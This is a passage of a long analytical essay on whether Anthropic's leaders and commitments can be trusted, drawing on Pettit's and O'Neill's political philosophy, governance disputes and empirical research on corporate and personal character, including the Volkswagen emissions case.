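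The text contains no evidence, and some of its claims have more support elsewhere than others. The first is largely undisputed. The Center for AI Safety quotes Anthropic as warning that full self-improvement "might increase the risks of humans losing control over AI systems", and as telling investors that faster development was "strengthening our leadership position". Tegmark told The National that the company warns of extinction in public and boasts to investors in private. But Mint found a similar boast in the company's public filing with the American securities regulator, about a "virtuous cycle" in which each Claude helps build the next. This makes it hard to show that Anthropic is concealing its position, though critics can still accuse it of knowingly doing something it considers dangerous.

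Anthropic weakened its pledges when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, but the charge that it did so quietly is unfair. Exame notes that the company gave its reasons for the revision and that co-founder Jared Kaplan defended it in an interview with *Time*. The charge of self-serving lobbying is harder to judge, because Anthropic has supported some safety laws and resisted others.

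"Not a safe AI company" could mean that Anthropic is no safer than its rivals, or that it is safer but still not safe enough. The signatories don't say which, and they offer no test of its models. They also allege an "attempt to amass power". Anthropic is certainly acquiring a lot of computing power, money and influence, but the signatories' three-sentence statement is too short to establish whether it wants them for their own sake.

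Some critics of Anthropic wouldn't sign. Nathan Lambert, an advocate of open models, believes the company is "power seeking" but found the statement too strong. Hendrycks says many AI safety groups privately agreed with it but feared losing future funding if they signed. He named none of them, so outsiders can't check this. His centre's newsletter also calls Anthropic's leadership "roughly" the sole funder of the AI safety field. That seems exaggerated, since other donors, notably Open Philanthropy, have spent heavily on the field for years. Still, some of the shares the founders have pledged to charity will probably go to organisations that are supposed to scrutinise Anthropic, which could give the founders influence over their critics.

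A columnist for Dossier accused the signatories of seeking power too, arguing that they want to hand the future to a central authority and that open models would be a better safeguard. MIRI wants an international agreement to put AI chips in monitored facilities, and the founder of ControlAI, another signatory, has proposed a single international consortium for the most advanced research. The columnist's argument doesn't show that the statement is wrong about Anthropic, but anyone who objects to concentrated power in a company needs to explain why a treaty organisation would be better.

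Anthropic did not immediately respond when The National asked for comment. In September it had answered similar accusations from Coxon by claiming "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Even if that is true, it doesn't address the signatories' complaint about power, which they raised as well.

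### A kind master

The philosopher Philip Pettit has spent much of his career on what is wrong with unchecked power. In *Republicanism* (1997), he considers a slave whose kind master never interferes with him. Pettit thinks the slave is plainly not free, because he can do as he likes only as long as his master is willing, so freedom must mean more than nobody getting in one's way. In a later book, Pettit uses Nora, the heroine of Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, who objects to needing her husband's permission even though he dotes on her and allows her almost everything except macaroons.

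Pettit holds that one person dominates another to the extent that he can interfere in the other's choices without the other controlling how he does it. Interference that people control is therefore not domination. If a man gives a friend the key to his drinks cabinet and tells her to return it only at a day's notice, she may refuse him the key every evening, but she does so on his instructions. This distinction may answer Dossier's columnist. A public body that restricts AI doesn't dominate citizens if they can contest its decisions and replace the people in charge, so the columnist's complaint applies only where they can't.

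The argument from domination applies even if Anthropic's executives are completely trustworthy. We can write the case against giving them some power, very crudely, as

*D* + (1 − *t*)*H*,

where *t* is the probability that they would use the power well, *H* is the harm if they didn't, and *D* is whatever is wrong with being at their mercy in the first place. Someone who merely suspects bad motives is relying on the second term. If good evidence raised *t* from 0.7 to 0.99, that term would shrink to a thirtieth of its size, and with perfect executives it would vanish. *D* would stay exactly where it was.

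Thompson's argument is somewhere between these. He accepts that the motives are good but fears that well-meaning people will talk themselves into doing harm, so *t* in his case depends on judgement as well as motive. Proof that Anthropic's leaders are wise as well as sincere would answer his objection but not Pettit's, because Pettit would still want to know what the rest of us could do if they stopped being wise.

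In *On the People's Terms* (2012), Pettit offers a rough check called the eyeball test, which is whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or deference. The safety groups that Hendrycks describes would fail it. A charity that depends on a company's money will work out for itself which statements not to sign, without being threatened and even if the company would never have punished it for signing.

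Some philosophers reject this account. Niko Kolodny, a Berkeley philosopher who signed the MisAnthropic Statement, has argued that Pettit's theory sets a standard that cannot be met, because enough of our neighbours could always band together and interfere with us. He thinks people's real grievance is being set beneath others as inferiors. A strict utilitarian would go further and set *D* at zero, arguing that power harms nobody unless it is misused. Kolodny's objection is a good reason not to count every bare possibility of interference as domination. It matters less here, because the worry about AI developers concerns a large, lasting and one-sided advantage, which his own theory also gives reasons to object to.

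How much Anthropic dominates people today varies a great deal. A customer that can switch models in an afternoon has little to fear, but one that has built its whole business around Claude has more to fear. A citizen who has never bought anything from the company can't respond by switching to a competitor.

### Amodei's discomfort and the less careful rival

Amodei accepts much of this objection. In November 2025, Anderson Cooper of CBS's *60 Minutes* asked him who had elected him and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Amodei replied that no one had, that he was deeply uncomfortable with a few companies and a few people making these decisions, and that this was one reason he had always favoured regulation.

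He went further a year later, after Axios reported that some people at Anthropic thought humanity should eventually surrender some decisions to superintelligent AI. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes him as replying that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". According to CIOL's *Dario Amodei Defends Human Control Over AI, Rejects Surrendering Decision-Making to Machines*, he compared the idea to old arguments for autocracy and said that governments, society, companies and individuals should share decisions about AI autonomy. He was talking about machines governing people, but if efficiency and security can't justify that, it is hard to see how they could justify giving the same power to an unelected chief executive.

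Being uncomfortable with one's own power does not limit it. When CBS asked Amodei in September 2026 whether he would give up the technology to the government, he said he would, to "the right combination of governments", because a single government could abuse it as easily as a single company. He then became less sure about "handing over" and spoke of oversight and joint governance, which would take years. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, which reproduces the exchange, objects that a democratic process would start by deciding whether to build such AI at all, and that Amodei has made that decision for everyone else. His worry about a single government is reasonable, and he can't create joint governance by himself, but in the meantime Anthropic decides how much say the public gets.

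Anthropic also replies that if a careful company is denied power, a less careful one will get it. It gave the same reason for dropping its unilateral commitments in February. The argument has some force against the MisAnthropic Statement, which names only one company and, as Exame points out, contains no specific request to investors. An investor persuaded by the statement might buy shares in a competitor.

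Several companies have also been able to argue that someone more careful had to be in the race, and each added another competitor by joining it. Altman and Elon Musk founded OpenAI in 2015 partly because they did not want Google to control advanced AI. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they did not trust its leaders, and Musk later started xAI, which he also presented as a safer alternative.

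The reply also assumes that withholding trust from a developer must weaken it relative to its rivals. Suppose two developers have equal power, and the careful one has a 10 per cent chance of misusing it while the other has a 30 per cent chance. The average risk is 20 per cent. If the public shuns the careful developer and all the power passes to its rival, the risk rises to 30 per cent, as Anthropic fears. If legislators instead leave the balance of power unchanged and impose outside checks that halve each developer's chance of misuse, the average risk falls to 10 per cent. They can do this without trusting the careful developer or giving its rival an advantage.

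## The view that developers should be trusted only where they can be checked

Legislators who impose outside checks on a developer don't first have to decide whether its leaders are good people. Some people think everyone should approach AI companies this way. When a developer makes a claim or promise, people who hold this view ask whether anyone could find out if it was false, and what would happen to the developer if someone did.

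Suppose a company would gain *g* by misleading a legislator, the chance of someone finding out is *q*, and exposure would cost the company *L*. If it cares only about its own interests, it will tell the truth when *qL* > *g*. For a lie worth $10 million with a one in five chance of exposure, *L* has to be more than $50 million. Principled leaders also dislike lying for its own sake. If we call the strength of that dislike *m*, they will lie only when

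*g* > *qL* + *m*.

Outsiders can't observe *m*, and much of the argument about Anthropic's sincerity is about how large *m* is. On this view, the public should raise *q* and *L* until *m* hardly matters, and be very reluctant to rely on a company where it can't do so.

### Intelligent accountability

The philosophical basis for this view is "intelligent accountability", an idea O'Neill (2002) described in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, a set of excerpts from her BBC Reith Lectures. She criticised British governments for supervising schools, hospitals and universities through targets and league tables. She wanted institutions to keep some room to govern themselves, within a framework of financial and other reporting. They would explain their successes and failures to people with enough time and experience to assess the evidence and give an independent judgement.

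Publishing more information does not by itself make a developer easier to check. O'Neill thinks we place trust well when we can trace a specific claim to a particular source and run some checks on it, and she notes that buying extra copies of a newspaper doesn't make its stories more credible. Anthropic's long reports on its models are therefore useful to the public mainly if someone competent can test their claims. She also thinks that deception, not secrecy, undermines trust, and a developer can refuse to publish its security arrangements without deceiving anybody.

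In her Gresham College lecture on audit, she says accountability works by penalising untrustworthy conduct and by giving non-experts evidence they can use. An investor who can't follow a company's accounts can still find out whether the auditor approved them.

Amodei, by contrast, called public hostility to AI "fundamentally a crisis of trust" in an August 2026 passage that the programmer Willison (2026) posted on his blog. He said the causes go back decades and doubted that a glitzy marketing campaign would win the trust back. He may be right about the marketing, but people who suspect AI companies of planning to take advantage of them are not necessarily wrong.

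In 2002, O'Neill doubted that Britain had a crisis of trust. People who told pollsters they distrusted companies still drank tap water, although they could have boiled it or bought bottled water. But she noted that when people can't opt out of something, their behaviour is poor evidence of either trust or mistrust. Claude's popularity may show that customers trust it to write their emails, but it can't show that citizens trust Anthropic's lobbyists, because nobody can opt out of a law.

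### Tying trust to structure

Mikhail Samin, who runs two small AI governance non-profits, argued in a November 2025 essay that Anthropic is untrustworthy and will remain so unless its governance changes. Much of his evidence concerns the company's lobbying (see "The record in lobbying, legislation and elections") and the weakening of its Responsible Scaling Policy (see "Whether safety commitments have held under pressure"). He also argues that good intentions would not be enough without a structure that holds executives to their word.

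People familiar with the leadership's thinking told Samin that breaches of the policy wouldn't matter much, because Anthropic's leaders don't make decisions by the letter of it. Samin doesn't name these people, so outsiders can't check the claim. If it is true, the board has a serious problem, because directors can't hold executives to rules that the executives don't use. He also worried about the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees who have no financial stake in Anthropic and can elect a majority of its board. He thought the directors they choose might be unable to dismiss the chief executive, depending on the terms of an unpublished agreement with investors.

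An older post, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, more modestly asked Anthropic to publish the agreement that sets out the trustees' powers, say whether the trustees had elected any directors, and promise to announce any changes. The post didn't claim that more powerful trustees would be better. Anthropic could have met this request whatever its leaders' motives, and anyone could have seen whether it had.

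Promises can be hard to check too. According to Samin, two early investors, Dustin Moskovitz and Nishad Singh, believed Anthropic had committed not to advance the frontier of AI capabilities. In March 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic itself said advanced that frontier. Some employees have since said that holding back was a strategic priority at the time but never an explicit commitment. The investors may have misunderstood Amodei, or he may have changed his mind, been deliberately vague, or lied. Outsiders can't tell which, but in each case an investor would be unwise to rely on a reassuring conversation that nobody wrote down.

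Even a written promise may be impossible to test. In March 2023, Anthropic said that, unless it had sufficient evidence otherwise, it would act as though AI might be extremely hard to make safe. It also said it would "sound the alarm" if the evidence pointed to the worst case. Samin complains that the company never explained how it would recognise such evidence or what it would then do. Without a stated threshold, it is very hard for anyone, including Anthropic, to show whether the company has kept this promise.

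He also recounts that some departing employees received severance agreements that barred them from criticising Anthropic or revealing that the agreements existed. In July 2024, after an outsider made this public, a co-founder said that the company was removing such terms and would not enforce them. Even a few such agreements matter for checking a company, because former employees are among the few people who know whether its other statements are true.

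One critic of the essay objected that calling a company "untrustworthy" is like calling a person "unreliable", because it assumes a standard without stating it. The critic is right on O'Neill's approach, which is to judge particular claims and promises. Samin makes dozens of specific allegations that readers can assess one at a time, and his general verdict adds little to them. He also says that other frontier developers are worse, so the verdict gives a customer no reason to switch to one of them.

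### Whether there is anybody to trust

Another researcher replied to Samin that it is "sort of a type error" to talk of trusting Anthropic. The company consists of executives, employees, directors, trustees, contractors and investors, who influence different things it does. He thinks people mostly use the word "trust" when deciding whether to make the company more powerful in general, for instance by working there.

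He wasn't defending Anthropic, and he thinks many of its staff take their leaders' statements too literally, which damages their understanding of the risks. But he also thinks an engineer with a full-time job would need a lot of time to become confident that the company was wrong about, say, a state bill. It might be better to delegate the judgement to someone with less of a conflict of interest, whose work many employees could use. This is close to O'Neill's proposal for independent judges, although he begins by rejecting the question of whether to trust the company.

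Other participants answered that a company makes decisions and statements, so people can sensibly ask whether it will do what it says. They have the better of this argument, for Bennett's reason that good people can make up a bad organisation. Suppose a board has promised to delay any model that is dangerous and whose safeguards are too weak. Three honest directors vote as follows:

| | Is it dangerous? | Are the safeguards too weak? | Delay it? |
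|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A company might promise not to release a dangerous model if its safeguards are too weak. Most of its directors could think a model is dangerous, and most could think its safeguards are too weak, but if only a minority think both, the board will vote to release it. Every director will have applied the promise faithfully, yet the company will have broken it according to the majority's view on each question. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Interviewing the directors about their values wouldn't reveal the problem. An outsider would have to know whether the board votes on each question separately or only on the final decision.

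The reply is still useful as advice about where to look. A company of well-meaning people can fail because its leaders have biased beliefs, because they report selectively without feeling that they are deceiving anyone, or because nobody supervises a team that cares less about the mission. Asking who was responsible for a particular letter to Congress, and who could have stopped it, is more helpful for finding such failures than asking whether we can trust Anthropic.

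### Whether market pressure makes character irrelevant

A more radical argument is that it doesn't matter who runs a developer, because the market determines how it behaves. Training frontier models takes enormous computing power, which only large technology companies and very rich investors can provide. They are unlikely to spend billions on a developer that might withhold its product for altruistic reasons when they could fund a less scrupulous one. So every frontier developer has to maximise profit or lose its place to one that does.

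Critics who made this argument in 2024 pointed to November 2023, when OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman. Microsoft, which had no seat on the board, nearly took most of OpenAI's talent and computing power within hours, and Altman got his job back. The critics concluded that outsiders should pay much less attention to boards and safety frameworks, since a framework lasts only as long as the company's leaders want it. They also opposed turning these frameworks into law, because legislators would start from an outline the companies had written.

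The critics thought of developers' policy teams as lobbyists, however sincere the people in them might be. An employee may drop a proposal without being told to if she can guess that her employer would dislike it. The critics made an exception for technical safety research, since companies also want their products to be reliable.

The argument depends on how much freedom the market leaves developers, because their leaders' character is irrelevant only if that freedom is close to zero. Suppose a developer could earn at most $10 billion a year, and its backers would abandon it if it earned less than $9 billion. Its leaders could then give up as much as $1 billion a year for their principles, whether by adding safeguards or by supporting a law that costs them sales.

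Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and now works at Anthropic, disputes the argument in *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview. According to a summary by his interviewer, Wiblin, he rejects the idea that AI companies all wish they could slow down but feel forced to race, and he thinks a developer that makes good choices can be safer without giving up much. Karnofsky's employer benefits if people believe this. But if some developers race because they want to, that reflects poorly on their leaders and makes those leaders' characters matter a great deal.

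The companies also behave differently in the same market. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic still supports export controls on chips, while OpenAI has stopped doing so. This suggests that market pressure leaves companies some freedom to choose, but the evidence is modest because the controls may suit Anthropic's business better. Anthropic's investors also have less formal power than the critics assumed, now that the founders' special share carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters. But Anthropic has about $800 billion of chip contracts, so it needs a great deal of revenue whoever has the votes. Market pressure therefore probably leaves its leaders some room to act on their principles, but less than their control of the votes would suggest.

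If the critics replied that every costly precaution is really an investment in long-term profit, their argument would fit almost anything a developer did, and legislators could no longer use it to predict what a developer would do. The critics also go too far in dismissing safety frameworks. Outsiders can compare a company's conduct with its published framework, and they can see when the company rewrites the framework. In 2024, the critics observed that Meta had published no framework and seemed to suffer no harm. Meta has since published one, presumably because it saw some advantage in doing so.

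### The limits of checking

O'Neill herself raises the objection that checks are never complete. We ask auditors to examine accounts, but then we have to ask whether the auditors are trustworthy. "At some point we just have to trust," she says. An evaluator inside an AI company likewise has to rely on the staff to say which models they are using.

Incomplete checks can still change behaviour. In the example above, a one in five chance of exposure could deter a $10 million lie, provided the penalty was large. The objection is stronger where a company must use discretion, because an honest decision can still be a bad one. The researcher who called trust a type error worries most that Anthropic's leaders are less concerned than he is about AI systems turning against human interests. He expects that, given ambiguous evidence, they would be much more likely than he would to keep building more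 powerful models. They could report that evidence honestly, so an auditor looking for false statements would find nothing wrong. For decisions like this, the public would need someone with the authority to overrule the company's leaders.

Heavy checking can also weaken good motives. O'Neill describes schools choosing an exam board because its papers are easier, and hospitals focusing on the procedures that shorten waiting lists fastest. She fears that constant suspicion will make professionals cynical and so give the public real grounds for mistrust. Warnock (2002), in *New cynics will never flourish*, a review of two of O'Neill's books, similarly argued that a culture of trusting no one leads to bad behaviour. In the formula, checks might raise *qL* from 10 to 30 but reduce *m* from 40 to 10, as staff come to see honesty as the compliance department's job. The total would fall from 50 to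 40, making lying more tempting.

Part of O'Neill's evidence is that people reported less trust in institutions as the checks multiplied, but she also doubts what such polls measure. She was writing mainly about teachers, nurses and police officers, few of whom could make a fortune by misleading the public. When a company has hundreds of billions of dollars at stake, protecting its conscience matters more than raising the chance of exposure only if that conscience is very strong. Her examples of perverse incentives are more worrying. If a campaign group ranked developers by how many safety bills they endorsed, a developer could endorse a bill in public while its lobbyists weakened it in private. This is a good reason to prefer informed judgement to scores, as she does.

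A third objection is that a careful company gets no reward if the public treats it like a careless one. But the same checks can produce different results for different developers. A company that really is more careful should gain from checks that show it, because its rivals could no longer get the same credit through advertising. The danger is that the checks cover only what companies choose to disclose. A developer that publishes long reports on its failures gives critics plenty of material, while one that publishes nothing may look better than it is. To avoid punishing candour, legislators would have to require similar disclosures from every developer.

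A developer can do better than its rivals when checked and still fall short. Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with a relatively strong safety culture that he still considers inadequate, and says people's opinions of the company depend on how hard they think it is to make AI safe. If that mainly requires competent operations and people who care about the future, he thinks Anthropic could manage it after fixing some faults. If it is much harder than that, he considers the outlook grim whichever company leads.

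### Where the positions disagree

The people who trust Anthropic because of its sacrifices, those who fear its power, and those who would trust it only where they can check it disagree mainly about these questions:

- Does care about safety predict honest lobbying and fair dealing? Anthropic's defenders need this to be true. Thompson accepts that its leaders are sincere but expects their sincerity to make them seek more power. People who rely on checks can leave the question open wherever the checks are good (see "Whether good conduct in one area predicts conduct in another").
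- Do commitments survive when keeping them becomes expensive? If they do, a company's promises are some protection even without outside enforcement. If the market eventually defeats them, the quality of the people who made them matters much less (see "Whether safety commitments have held under pressure").
- Who can overrule the executives? Defenders can regard the founders' control as protection against impatient investors, while critics regard it as the danger itself. Checks also achieve little if nobody can act on what they reveal (see "Who can overrule the executives").
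- What can outsiders actually check? A test of a model's ability to help with a cyberattack is easier to repeat than a private conversation with a senator. If political and commercial conduct is mostly beyond checking, people have to fall back on judging character or refuse to rely on the company there (see "Checking safety claims from outside" and "Checking political and commercial conduct").

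## Whether good conduct in one area predicts conduct in another

There are too few frontier AI developers to test statistically whether the careful ones lobby more honestly. But psychologists have studied for about a century whether people who behave well in one situation also behave well in others, and economists and accountants have looked for similar patterns in thousands of ordinary companies.

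### Honest on one test, dishonest on the next

In the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave more than 10,000 American schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, lie and steal in ways the children thought nobody would notice. In one test, the researchers secretly copied the children's exam papers, then returned the originals with an answer key and asked the children to mark their own work. The researchers could then tell who had changed their answers. In other tests, the children could exaggerate their athletic results, peep during a blindfold game, or pocket a coin from a box of puzzles.

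Hartshorne and May reported in *Studies in Deceit* (1928) that children who cheated in one setting often behaved honestly in another. The average correlation between different kinds of test was about 0.23. With that correlation, if half the children cheated on each test, about 62 per cent of those who were honest on one test would be honest on another, compared with 38 per cent of those who cheated on the first.

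Children in a study of cheating behaved much more consistently when the situation stayed the same than when it changed. Copying from an answer key on one test correlated at about 0.8 with copying from a key on a similar test months later, according to Lee Ross and Richard Nisbett's *The Person and the Situation* (1991).

The philosopher John Doris drew on these results in *Lack of Character* (2002), along with experiments on obedience and on helping strangers. He argued that few people have broad traits such as honesty or courage, though they may have narrow ones. A man may be reliably brave when sailing in rough weather with his friends and still be a coward elsewhere. Gilbert Harman had gone further in 1999, suggesting that ordinary character traits may not exist at all. If companies also have only narrow traits, a developer could be reliably careful when testing models for biological risks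 without being principled in general.

Gopal Sreenivasan replied in 2002 that the children may not have seen Hartshorne and May's tests as the researchers did. A boy who pockets a coin with no obvious owner may not think he is stealing. He could then be consistent by his own standards but look inconsistent to the researchers.

Another reply is that single acts are noisy, so we should compare averages. The psychologist Seymour Epstein showed in 1979 that people's behaviour looks far more stable when averaged over many days. The same arithmetic applies to the children. If every pair of tests correlates at *r*, then a child's total over *k* tests correlates with the total over *k* different tests at

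*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

With *r* = 0.23 and nine tests, this comes to 0.73, so some children really were more honest than others overall. But it is much harder to predict a single new act. The correlation between a nine-test total and one further test is

*r*√*k* / √(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*),

or about 0.41, and it can never exceed √*r*, about 0.48, however long the record. By analogy, a long record might tell us a fair amount about a developer's average conduct over the next decade and much less about its next letter to a senator.

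The calculation also depends on the nine tests all being of different kinds. But several of the sacrifices on Amodei's list, such as the biological filters and the delayed models, are more like repeats of the same test, and mostly show how Anthropic will treat the next dangerous model.

Some evidence on adults gives more support for extending trust from one area to another. In 2019, John Griffin, Samuel Kruger and Gonzalo Maturana used leaked customer data from Ashley Madison, a website for people seeking affairs. Police officers and financial advisers who had paid to use the site were significantly more likely to have a record of professional misconduct. Companies whose chief executive or finance chief had used it were more than twice as likely to have committed corporate misconduct. Dishonesty at home therefore seems to predict dishonesty at work, at least when the same person is responsible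 for both. But the study is about misconduct, and good conduct may be weaker evidence of honesty, since a person who has never deceived a spouse may never have wanted to.

### The halo effect

People generally expect more consistency than the children showed. In 1920, the psychologist Edward Thorndike examined the ratings that army officers had given their subordinates. Officers who rated a man's physique highly also tended to rate his intelligence, leadership and character highly, and these ratings were more closely correlated than Thorndike thought the qualities themselves could be. He used the word "halo" for this error, in which a general impression of someone influences judgements of his separate qualities.

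Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson demonstrated the halo effect in a 1977 experiment. They showed students one of two filmed interviews with the same teacher, who was warm in one and cold in the other. Students who saw the warm version liked his appearance, mannerisms and foreign accent, while most of those who saw the cold version found them irritating. The students generally denied that how much they liked him had affected these judgements. A legislator may therefore be wrong to feel confident that her opinion of a developer's safety work doesn't affect how she judges its views on copyright.

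Prosecutors also seem to be susceptible to a company's reputation for social responsibility. *Crime, Punishment and the Value of Corporate Social Responsibility* (Hong, Kubik and colleagues, 2019) examined 131 cases from 1989 to 2016 under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which forbids American companies to bribe foreign officials. Almost all such cases end in a negotiated agreement between the company and the government. The study tested whether companies with better social-responsibility ratings received smaller penalties relative to the revenue from their bribes, which was estimated where the case files didn't give it.

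The ratings came from KLD, a commercial research firm that graded companies on about 60 indicators and subtracted the "concerns" from the "strengths". One extra point, which a company could gain by giving more to charity, was associated with a 30 per cent lower penalty, or $6.6 million off the average penalty.

The better-rated companies may have committed milder offences in ways the data missed. To account for this, Hong and colleagues used the length of the legal code in each company's home state. Companies in states with longer codes tend to have better ratings, but a long code in Ohio shouldn't affect how a subsidiary behaves in China. Using this method, they estimated the reduction at 65 per cent, or $14.3 million.

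The size of the effect is quite uncertain. *Crime, Punishment and the Halo Effect of Corporate Social Responsibility* (Hong and Liskovich, 2015), an earlier version of the study, put it at only $2 million. Part of the difference may come from which case each version treats as typical, since 30 per cent of the median penalty in the later study is also about $2 million. The earlier version found no link between ratings and either the bribes or the companies' cooperation with investigators, which makes a halo a more plausible explanation. But the prosecutors needn't all have been biased, because an admired company could insist on a better deal if both sides expected a jury to go easier on it.

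The same data offer weak evidence that good conduct in one area carries over to another. Companies in the bribery cases had an average rating of about −1, compared with 0.1 among all rated companies. Either well-rated companies bribe less, or the government pursues them less often.

### Honest accounts and low taxes

Accounting offers a partial test of this, because researchers can look for doubtful figures without waiting for a regulator to act. Managers can raise a year's reported profits by being optimistic about which customers will pay their debts, or by cutting research spending just before the year ends. Kim, Park and Wier, in *Is Earnings Quality Associated with Corporate Social Responsibility?* (2012), found that socially responsible companies were less likely to use either kind of manipulation, and less likely to be investigated by the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission. After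 accounting for the companies' reputations and financial performance, they concluded that ethical concerns were the likely explanation.

Their result on investigations is the weakest of these, because a halo effect could make officials less suspicious of an admired company. The results on the accounts don't have this problem. But Yoon, Kim and Lee (2019) ran a similar test on Korean companies in *Is Earnings Quality Associated with Corporate Social Responsibility?* and found only weak support, all from one group of firms.

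The results for tax are very different. In a 2016 paper, Angela Davis, David Guenther, Linda Krull and Brian Williams compared American companies' responsibility ratings with the taxes they paid over five years. They reported that better-rated companies paid a smaller share of their profits in tax and spent more on lobbying about it. According to the American Accounting Association, companies in the top fifth for responsibility were about 158 per cent more likely than the rest to lobby on tax. If 10 in 100 of the other companies lobbied on tax, about 26 in 100 of the top fifth would do so.

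Lobbying on tax isn't dishonest, and Guenther said the findings don't fit the idea that American companies consider it unethical to pay the minimum tax. This may explain why the accounting and tax results differ. A finance director can sincerely believe that falsifying the accounts is wrong and that minimising tax is her job. Sreenivasan made the same point about the boy with the coin. To predict whether a careful developer will fight a law it dislikes, we would need to know whether its leaders think their ethical commitments apply to lobbying or see it as ordinary business.

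### The Business Roundtable's signatories

In August 2019, the chief executives of 181 companies signed a statement by the Business Roundtable, an American lobbying group for large companies. They promised to deliver value to employees, communities and other stakeholders as well as shareholders. Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2023), in *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?*, checked whether the signatories behaved better than their peers.

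The researchers compared 141 publicly traded signatories with 3,961 other companies in 2018 and 2020. The signatories were unusually large, so the researchers gave more weight to other companies that resembled them in size, profitability, debt and other traits. They looked up violations of federal law with penalties above $5,000 and found that signatories were 21.2 percentage points more likely to have committed one in a given year. Across the weighted sample, 54.3 per cent had a violation, which implies roughly 65 per cent of signatories and 44 per cent of similar companies. The gap was 14.3 points for labour violations and 10.8 points for environmental ones, and neither gap shrank after the companies signed.

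Most of the fines were small, with a median below $10,000 for workplace safety. But federal law keeps fines low relative to the harm done, so their size doesn't show that the offences were minor. Inspectors also have more to find at a company with more factories, and weighting can't fully correct for this. For major labour settlements and securities cases, Raghunandan and Rajgopal found no significant difference in either direction. Their results are therefore better evidence that the pledge failed to predict good conduct than that it predicted bad conduct.

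They also estimated that signatories spent 4.4 times as much on lobbying. That figure includes companies that spent nothing, and the statistical method treats a move from zero to any spending as an enormous increase. Among companies that did lobby, the gap was substantially smaller. Some gap is also unsurprising, because the signatories were members of a lobbying association.

Dammann and Lawrence (2024), in *CEOs' Endorsements of Stakeholder Values*, reached the opposite conclusion about the same statement. They regard signing as a credible signal, because a chief executive who signs and then mistreats workers risks public shame. Signatories were 1.8 to 1.9 percentage points more likely to leave Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. They also had higher ratings for their treatment of workers and communities, and these ratings later improved, although the result for workers wasn't very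 robust. Signing didn't predict improvement in environmental performance or product responsibility.

The Russian result is hard to interpret because Dammann and Lawrence adjusted for size and industry but not for how much business each company had in Russia. Most of the more than 4,000 companies in the sample presumably had little business there to give up, whereas the signatories included many multinationals.

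Their other results depend on commercial ratings. Raghunandan and Rajgopal agree that such ratings rank the signatories above their peers, but in earlier work they found that the ratings correlate with how much a company discloses and are unrelated to its violations or emissions. So the two papers disagree mainly about whether ratings measure what the signatories did. Government penalties are an imperfect measure too, but a company can't improve its penalty record by disclosing more. According to Columbia Business School, Rajgopal questions the point of pledges that nobody can enforce.

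### Good works that make room for bad ones

Doing good in one area could make people behave worse in another, an effect psychologists call moral licensing. Benoît Monin and Dale Miller found in 2001 that people who had just had the chance to reject blatantly sexist statements were then more willing to say that a job suited a man. In 2015, Irene Blanken and colleagues combined 91 studies and found a modest effect of about 0.31 standard deviations. In 2019, Niclas Kuper and Antonia Bott corrected for journals' preference for positive results and found a much smaller effect, perhaps none.

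The economists John List and Fatemeh Momeni tested the idea by hiring workers online to transcribe scanned text. They paid the workers in advance and told some of them that the employer would also give money to charity. Workers could shirk by declaring a readable image unreadable. Roughly a quarter more workers shirked when the employer was charitable, which List and Momeni attributed to licensing. The experiment didn't include chief executives or people who have spent years at a company because they believe in its mission, but it is evidence against assuming that a worthy employer has honest staff.

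Companies can also use good works to gain influence. Marianne Bertrand and colleagues found in a 2020 paper that when a member of Congress joined a committee that mattered to a large American company, the company's charitable foundation gave more to charities in that member's district. They estimated that 6.3 per cent of corporate charitable giving may be political, about two and a half times what the companies' political action committees gave to candidates.

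In a second paper, Bertrand and colleagues studied public comments on proposed federal rules from 2003 to 2016. Soon after a company gave money to a non-profit, the non-profit was more likely to comment on the same rules as the company, and its comments were more similar to the company's than other non-profits' comments were. Companies may choose to fund groups that already agree with them, so the donations may not have changed anyone's mind. Even so, an official who treated the non-profit's comments as independent would be counting the company's view twice.

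### Volkswagen's 91 points

On 10 September 2015, the Dow Jones Sustainability Index ranked Volkswagen the most sustainable carmaker in the world. The company scored 91 out of 100, with top marks for its policies on compliance and corruption and for its climate strategy.

Eight days later, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of cheating on emissions tests with about 482,000 diesel cars. The cars' software detected emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen soon admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide contained the software.

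The evidence had come from researchers at West Virginia University, who drove the cars with measuring equipment attached and published their results in 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year. It confessed to the regulators on 3 September 2015, a week before it took first place in the index. Volkswagen lost its place in the index in October and pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States in 2017.

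This case doesn't prove that good reputations are worthless. People remember it because the company's conduct contrasted so sharply with its reputation. To judge the ratings, we would need to know the rate of fraud among both well-rated and badly rated companies. If one in twenty well-rated companies committed a serious fraud, compared with one in five badly rated ones, the ratings would be very useful, even though newspapers would still have many frauds at well-rated companies to report.

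Volkswagen had a reputation for environmental care and cheated on an environmental test. Its reputation was undeserved in its own area, so the case isn't really about whether trust transfers from one area to another. A carmaker with clean engines that lied to its suppliers would be a better example of failed transfer. The Volkswagen case does illustrate the difference between assessing a company's policies and questionnaire answers, as the index did, and measuring its cars' emissions.

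### How much a better reputation is worth

The size of a transfer depends on how differently principled and unprincipled companies behave in the second area. Suppose that principled companies lobby fairly with probability 0.8 and others with probability 0.4. If *p* is the probability that a company is principled, then

P(fair lobbying) = 0.8*p* + 0.4(1 − *p*) = 0.4 + 0.4*p*.

A set of costly safety choices that raised *p* from 25 to 50 per cent would raise the probability of fair lobbying from 50 to 60 per cent. An observer who doubled her belief in the company's principles should therefore expect only slightly better lobbying. Other assumptions give different results:

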